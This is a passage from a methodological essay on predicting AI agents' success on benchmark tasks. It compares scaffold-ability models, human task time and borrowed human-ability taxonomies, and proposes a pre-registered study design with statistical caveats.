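An evaluator can treat a tool as raising the agent's ability or as lowering the task's demand. Suppose the invoice task has a demand of 3 for remembering to do something later, and the model has a level of 1. A scaffold that displays "correct the stored records" at every turn might make a difference of two levels. Counting it as part of the agent raises the agent's level to 3, and counting it as part of the task lowers the demand to 1. Either way, level and demand are equal. But if one colleague profiles the agent with the reminder and another rates the task as if the reminder were part of it, they count it twice and predict that the agent will succeed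 easily.

### Adding a scaffold's ability to a model's

It would be expensive to rate every task again for every scaffold. Ge and colleagues have some evidence that this may not be necessary, at least for overall difficulty. They extended the item response model by giving the scaffold an ability of its own:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − d))

The formula had an AUC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when tested on agents whose model and scaffold had each appeared in the training data, but never together. A baseline that predicted each task's average success rate for every agent scored 0.852 and 0.839.

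The evidence that the two abilities add, rather than combine in some other way, is weaker. In a separate test on SWE-bench Verified, adding them gave an AUC of 0.939, while using only the higher or only the lower of the two gave 0.937. In the combined data from four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once. With a single pairing, nobody can tell whether the scaffold is good in general or just suits that model. Ge and colleagues also warn that the abilities may stop adding as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

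If the formula is right, a rater can score a task's difficulty without specifying a scaffold. Suppose a model has an ability of 2, and the evaluator switches from a scaffold with an ability of 0.5 to one with an ability of −0.5. The chance of success falls from 62% to 38% on a task with a difficulty of 2, and from 38% to 18% on a task with a difficulty of 3. Both tasks become harder for the agent, but their order of difficulty stays the same.

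However, the formula assumes that a scaffold helps equally on every task (in log-odds), and these tests don't check this. Even the model that Ge and colleagues use as a ceiling gives each agent a single ability for all tasks. A reminder about unfinished work should help much more on the invoice task than on a ten-minute, one-part repair. The reminder could change which of the two tasks is harder, and an evaluator who used only this formula wouldn't see why.

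It is therefore reasonable to leave out the scaffold when giving a single difficulty score to coding tasks like those Ge and colleagues studied. An ability profile should account for the scaffold, because a terminal reduces the need for mental arithmetic but leaves the need for deduction almost unchanged. Raters should at least state which tools their ratings assume.

### Familiarity and length

Comparing a model's ability levels with a task's demands may give the wrong forecast even when both are accurate. A model may answer a very demanding question because it saw the answer in training. It may also fail an undemanding question because the type is unfamiliar, which could be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed an 11-move puzzle but solved a 31-move one.

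Familiarity with a test can also distort the estimate of an agent's level. Prunty and colleagues note that the published tests of human abilities, or close copies of them, are probably in the training data. A model might pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs by matching it to similar tests, then fail in a new situation. Its score would then overstate its level.

Task length causes a different error. Zhou and colleagues imagine an exercise with ten simple additions, scored as correct only if all ten are right. The exercise demands no more quantitative reasoning than one addition, but gives the system ten chances to fail.

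ADeLe handles these influences by rating them separately, on its scales for atypicality and volume. This improves forecasts but weakens the original argument, because success no longer follows from abilities and demands alone. Volume is fairly easy to estimate, but raters outside the AI companies have to guess at atypicality.

### Ackerman's case for testing the work itself

Ackerman argues against using general abilities to compare people with AI. He calls human ability assessment "fundamentally mismatched" to the question of whether AI can replace human workers. Psychologists designed ability tests to predict which people would do well in school, training or a job. Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, asks people to complete patterns of shapes. A high score may suggest that someone would learn plumbing quickly, but it doesn't show that they can fix a pipe. Ackerman compares ability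 without skill to a robot arm that has enormous potential but no software.

He prefers what the French psychologist Alfred Binet called the pedagogical method, which tests what someone knows and can do. During the First World War, psychologists used trade tests to find recruits who could work as electricians, butchers or cooks without further training. The best of these tests had people demonstrate the work. Ackerman proposes a modern version:

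1. Find occupations that require a test, preferably one that combines questions with practical work.
2. Ask experts to sort the jobs or tasks by how similar their ability and skill demands are.
3. Group them statistically and choose some from each group.
4. Adapt the existing tests for both people and AI.

His objection applies most directly to Hendrycks and colleagues, who adapt tests of human abilities for AI. They accept part of it, saying that their score doesn't directly predict automation. The objection applies less to ADeLe, which estimates abilities from results on existing benchmarks and has separate scales for knowledge.

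His alternative also has problems. Most licensing tests measure minimum competence, so they can't show which of two candidates who pass is better, as Ackerman acknowledges. They are also designed for adults, so a bookkeeping exam doesn't need to check whether the candidate can tell a copy of the accounts from the original. His second step still relies on people to judge what tasks demand.

Most agent benchmarks are already trade tests in Ackerman's sense, since the agent has to do the work. Passing the invoice task is better evidence that an agent can repair invoices than any reasoning score is. But evaluators also want to know how the agent would do on the payroll program, which nobody has tested it on, and for that they need to know what the two tasks have in common.

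### Which descriptions keep their meaning

Nobody can undo the correction to the records, whether a person or an agent makes it, but the task's memory demand may depend on who does it. An engineer may need a memorisation level of 3, while an agent that can search its log may not. The table sorts the methods by what happens when an agent replaces a person.

| Description | Meaning for an agent | New evidence needed |
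|---|---|---|
| Task characteristics, such as a permanent step or hidden tests | the same | how much each one affects agents' success |
| Goals and feedback in a hierarchical task analysis | the same | how often agents fail at each operation |
| O*NET's job families and work activities | the same, as labels for kinds of work | whether success differs between categories when tasks are equally long |
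| Experts' cues | the same facts about the task, though an agent may use others | whether agents respond to them |
| Wood's counts of acts and cues | different if the agent takes another route | a count for the agent's own route |
| Fleishman's scales and ADeLe | partly different, because agents use other methods and tools | whether ratings predict the success of agents with stated tools |
| Human time, GOMS times and HEART's error probabilities | none directly, because they describe people | how they relate to agents' success, checked again for new agents |

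A task description can still make sense for agents without helping to forecast their performance, as a word count of the complaint would. The time people take to do a task describes only people, but it predicts agents' success on software tasks well because METR and others have measured the relation many times. Ability scales and the effects of permanent steps and hidden tests need the same kind of measurement for agents before anyone can rely on them.

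## How to test a borrowed taxonomy on agent tasks

To test whether Fleishman's scales or ADeLe can forecast agents' success, an evaluator has to compare them with simpler descriptions of the tasks: the time a human takes, a home-made rubric and text embeddings. Embeddings need no theory of tasks. If they forecast as well as the taxonomy does, its categories make the description easier to read but don't improve the forecast.

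The taxonomy's incremental validity over human time is

gain = R²(human time and taxonomy) − R²(human time alone)

Suppose a taxonomy alone accounts for 60% of the variation in success, human time alone accounts for 70%, and the two together account for 72%. The taxonomy then adds only two percentage points to what human time already accounts for.

### How much human time already predicts

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated the difficulty of METR's original 170 tasks from AI models' results, then compared it with human time. The logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty (R² = 0.81), which leaves at most 19% for a taxonomy to explain, and some of that is noise. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, R² was only 0.45 between predicted times and the first human solver's times. They also asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate human times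 from task descriptions. These estimates put the Cybench tasks in roughly the right order but were too high, and on SWE-bench Verified they were too close together. A taxonomy that predicts difficulty better than such estimates might still predict it less well than measured times do.

The relation between human time and difficulty is weaker in a more varied collection. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) found a rank correlation of about 0.42 across 1,676 agent tasks with human times.

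METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, measures the relation between task length and failure by how much the odds of failure grow when length doubles. On METR's own tasks, the odds are multiplied by about 1.8, so a model that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks should succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks. METR considered the relation too weak for a time horizon if the odds were multiplied by less than 1.28 for most models. At that threshold, a 50% success rate would fall to 44% when task length doubled.

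| Benchmark | Measure of length | Relation to AI models' success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | mostly measured human times | strong |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes | stronger than on METR's tasks |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | experts' times | strong for GPT-4 Turbo, weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | length of the video | weak |
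| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | price of the job | not significant for o1 |

Video length and price are imperfect measures of human time, because a person can skip through a long video and a high price may reflect something other than hours. The last two rows therefore don't show that human time is a poor predictor. The LiveCodeBench times came from the labels "easy", "medium" and "hard", so the strong relation partly shows that the labels are good. On GPQA, the relation weakened as models approached perfect scores, so a benchmark that agents have nearly mastered is a poor place to test any description of tasks.

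METR also estimated that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. The exact ratio is uncertain because METR had only overall scores for the visual computer use benchmarks and assumed the same slope as on its own tasks. Even so, adding the label "visual computer use" would have greatly improved forecasts based on human time. A borrowed taxonomy tested across several domains should therefore have to predict better than human time plus a domain label. Otherwise, its apparent success may come only from separating the domains.

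### Errors in human time

Errors in human task times can make a useless taxonomy look useful. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four.

How much this matters depends on how widely the tasks vary in length. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 30 hours, estimated times with errors as large as those METR found have a reliability of about 0.81. If the tasks take between one and eight hours, the reliability is only 0.25.

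Suppose a task's true length accounts for 64% of the variation in success and the rest is random. Measured times with a reliability of 0.6 would account for 0.64 × 0.6, or 38%. Now suppose we add a "reasoning" scale that is really another measure of length, equally reliable and with independent errors. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the two measures together have a reliability of 0.75, so they account for 0.64 × 0.75, or 48%. The scale seems to add ten percentage points even though it measures only length.

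More human attempts per task would reduce this problem. The evaluator can also check for it by collecting a second, independent estimate of human time for every task. If that estimate improves the forecast as much as the taxonomy does, the taxonomy may only be measuring how long tasks take.

### Too many scales for too few tasks

The AIR project's regressions of 1971 had between 20 and 27 tasks each. The usual correction for a small sample is

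adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

where n is the number of tasks and k the number of predictors. The AIR researchers applied it only for the predictors they kept, which they had chosen after seeing the data. For task characteristics, counting all six candidates lowers the published correlation of 0.82 to 0.80. The 0.73 for tracking tasks becomes 0.68 if that regression also began with six.

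The correction is larger when an evaluator uses a whole taxonomy. If they fit 21 cognitive scales to 100 agent tasks and get an R of 0.50, the adjusted R is 0.22. Even that is too high for new tasks, because it assumes the best possible weights, and weights fitted to 100 tasks will be somewhat off.

Scales that rise and fall together cause a further problem. Suppose each extra level of planning or reasoning lowers an agent's success rate by 10 percentage points, and a study could estimate each effect with a standard error of 4 points if the two demands were unrelated. If they correlate at r, the standard error grows by a factor of

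1 / √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.90, the correlation Farina and Wheaton found between two of their scales, the standard error grows to 9.2 points, and about one study in seven would find that needing more planning makes a task easier. The combined effect of the two demands would still have a standard error of only about 4 points. The forecasts can therefore be good even when the individual weights are nearly meaningless, so an evaluator should judge the taxonomy's scales as a group.

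### What unreliable ratings hide

A taxonomy can also fail a test because the raters were poor. The attenuation formula gives the correlation a study should expect to see:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of success rates)

Suppose the true correlation between a task's reasoning demand and agents' success has a magnitude of 0.50, and success rates measured over repeated runs have a reliability of 0.80. If one rater with a reliability of 0.30 rates reasoning demand, the observed correlation would be about 0.24. Averaging the ratings of five such raters would raise it to 0.37. A study would need about 130 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller correlation, but about 55 for the larger one.

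A null result from a single rater is therefore weak evidence against the taxonomy. However, an evaluator shouldn't correct the correlation for unreliability and report the larger figure as the taxonomy's forecasting ability, because anyone who uses the taxonomy will have to forecast from the same imperfect ratings.

### Keeping related tasks together

Cross-validation tests a forecast on tasks that the researcher left out when fitting the weights. The results can be misleading if the remaining tasks are too similar to the ones left out. METR's current set has 228 tasks in about 80 families, each with one to 20 similar tasks. In one family from the original set, the agent has to produce crosswords of different sizes.

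Suppose a task set includes a family of 20 crosswords, and an agent is bad at all of them. If a researcher holds out a random fifth of the set, about 16 crosswords will remain for training. A predictor that uses embeddings can then recognise the other four as crosswords and correctly predict failure, even if the embeddings contain nothing useful about an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. A predictor that uses profiles of 21 ability scores can do the same, because the crosswords will have nearly identical profiles. Human time is a single number and can hardly identify a family, so random splits unfairly favour the richer descriptions.

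To avoid this, METR leaves out one whole family at a time when it compares forecasting curves. It found that curves with the same slope for every model predicted better than curves with separate slopes. A taxonomy should therefore have to predict better than human time does with a common slope.

Related tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. If half of the variation not explained by human time is shared within families, 228 tasks in 80 equally sized families provide only about as much evidence as 120 independent tasks. Kwa and colleagues reduce the influence of large families by weighting each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

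The same concern applies to Ge and colleagues' tests on randomly held-out coding tasks. Tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from large shared repositories such as Django, and features like codebase size may partly identify the repository. Their tests on entirely new benchmarks avoid this problem.

Holding out whole benchmarks is the hardest test. Krsteski and Meyer tried it with 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including web navigation, office work and cybersecurity. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, after putting the difficulties in each benchmark on the same scale:

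| Description | New tasks from familiar benchmarks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy here is how uncertain a small language model is about each next word in a written analysis of the task. The embeddings did much worse than in Ge and colleagues' study of coding tasks, perhaps because the embedding model was small, so a fair comparison needs a strong embedding model. More flexible statistical models didn't help either. In a separate comparison, a random forest beat linear regression on familiar benchmarks (0.475 to 0.451) but did worse on new ones (0.130 to 0.295).

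Krsteski and Meyer also show why AUC is a poor measure for this purpose. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced 0.806, even though this can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. The ceiling was 0.937. A better measure is how often the forecast picks the harder of two tasks from one benchmark. Guessing is right 50% of the time, and the linear regression was right 60% of the time on new benchmarks.

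### A study plan

A study that avoids these problems could work as follows.

1. **Choose 300 tasks, 25 from each of 12 benchmarks in several domains.** Many small samples are better than a few large ones because benchmarks differ so much. The correlation of 0.295 for new benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.23 between benchmarks, so an average over three could easily be off by 0.26, compared with 0.13 for twelve. At least three benchmarks should be new, so that no rater can know how agents did on them.

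2. **Have two people complete every task.** This supplies human times and exposes broken tasks. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, which found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. No description of the work could predict those failures properly.

3. **Use separate groups of raters.** Two language models from different companies rate all 300 tasks. Five engineers or other specialists and five trained analysts rate 100 of them, so that the evaluator can compare the groups and check whether human ratings forecast better. Raters in the 1970 pilot needed about a minute per ability, so rating 21 cognitive abilities would take the ten people about 350 hours in total. Everyone also fills in a home-made rubric and estimates human time, using the same materials.

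4. **Publish the ratings and the analysis code before the first run.** This prevents circular ratings and stops the researcher from picking whichever scales happen to work.

5. **Run four models in three scaffolds each, six times per task.** In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), two of five models did significantly better on the same tasks with METR's old testing software than with its replacement, so results from one scaffold may not hold for another. This makes 21,600 runs. At the cost that Ge and colleagues cite for SWE-bench Verified, that would be roughly $15,000 to $22,000, though long tasks would cost much more.

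6. **Hold out each benchmark in turn.** The researcher forecasts difficulty from human time and a domain label, then adds the second time estimate, the home-made rubric, the embeddings or the taxonomy. A final comparison uses everything, with and without the taxonomy.

A pilot could use existing results, such as *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 923,158 records from 745 agents on 30 benchmarks. But language models may have seen discussions of those benchmarks in training, so the main test needs new runs and some new tasks.

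The evaluator should also include about 20 pairs of tasks that differ in only one feature, such as the invoice task with and without a command that restores the original records. If agents succeed much more often on one task in a pair, but both have the same scores under the taxonomy, then the taxonomy does not capture a feature that affects success, even if its forecasts are accurate overall.

Finally, the evaluator has to state in advance what would count as failure. Suppose the taxonomy is worth the raters' time only if it raises the average rank correlation on held-out benchmarks by at least 0.05 over what human time, the domain label and the home-made rubric already achieve. The taxonomy passes if the measured gain is at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. It fails if the whole interval is below 0.05, and any other result is inconclusive. Even a gain of 0.08 would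 count against the taxonomy if adding a second estimate of human time instead produced the same gain.
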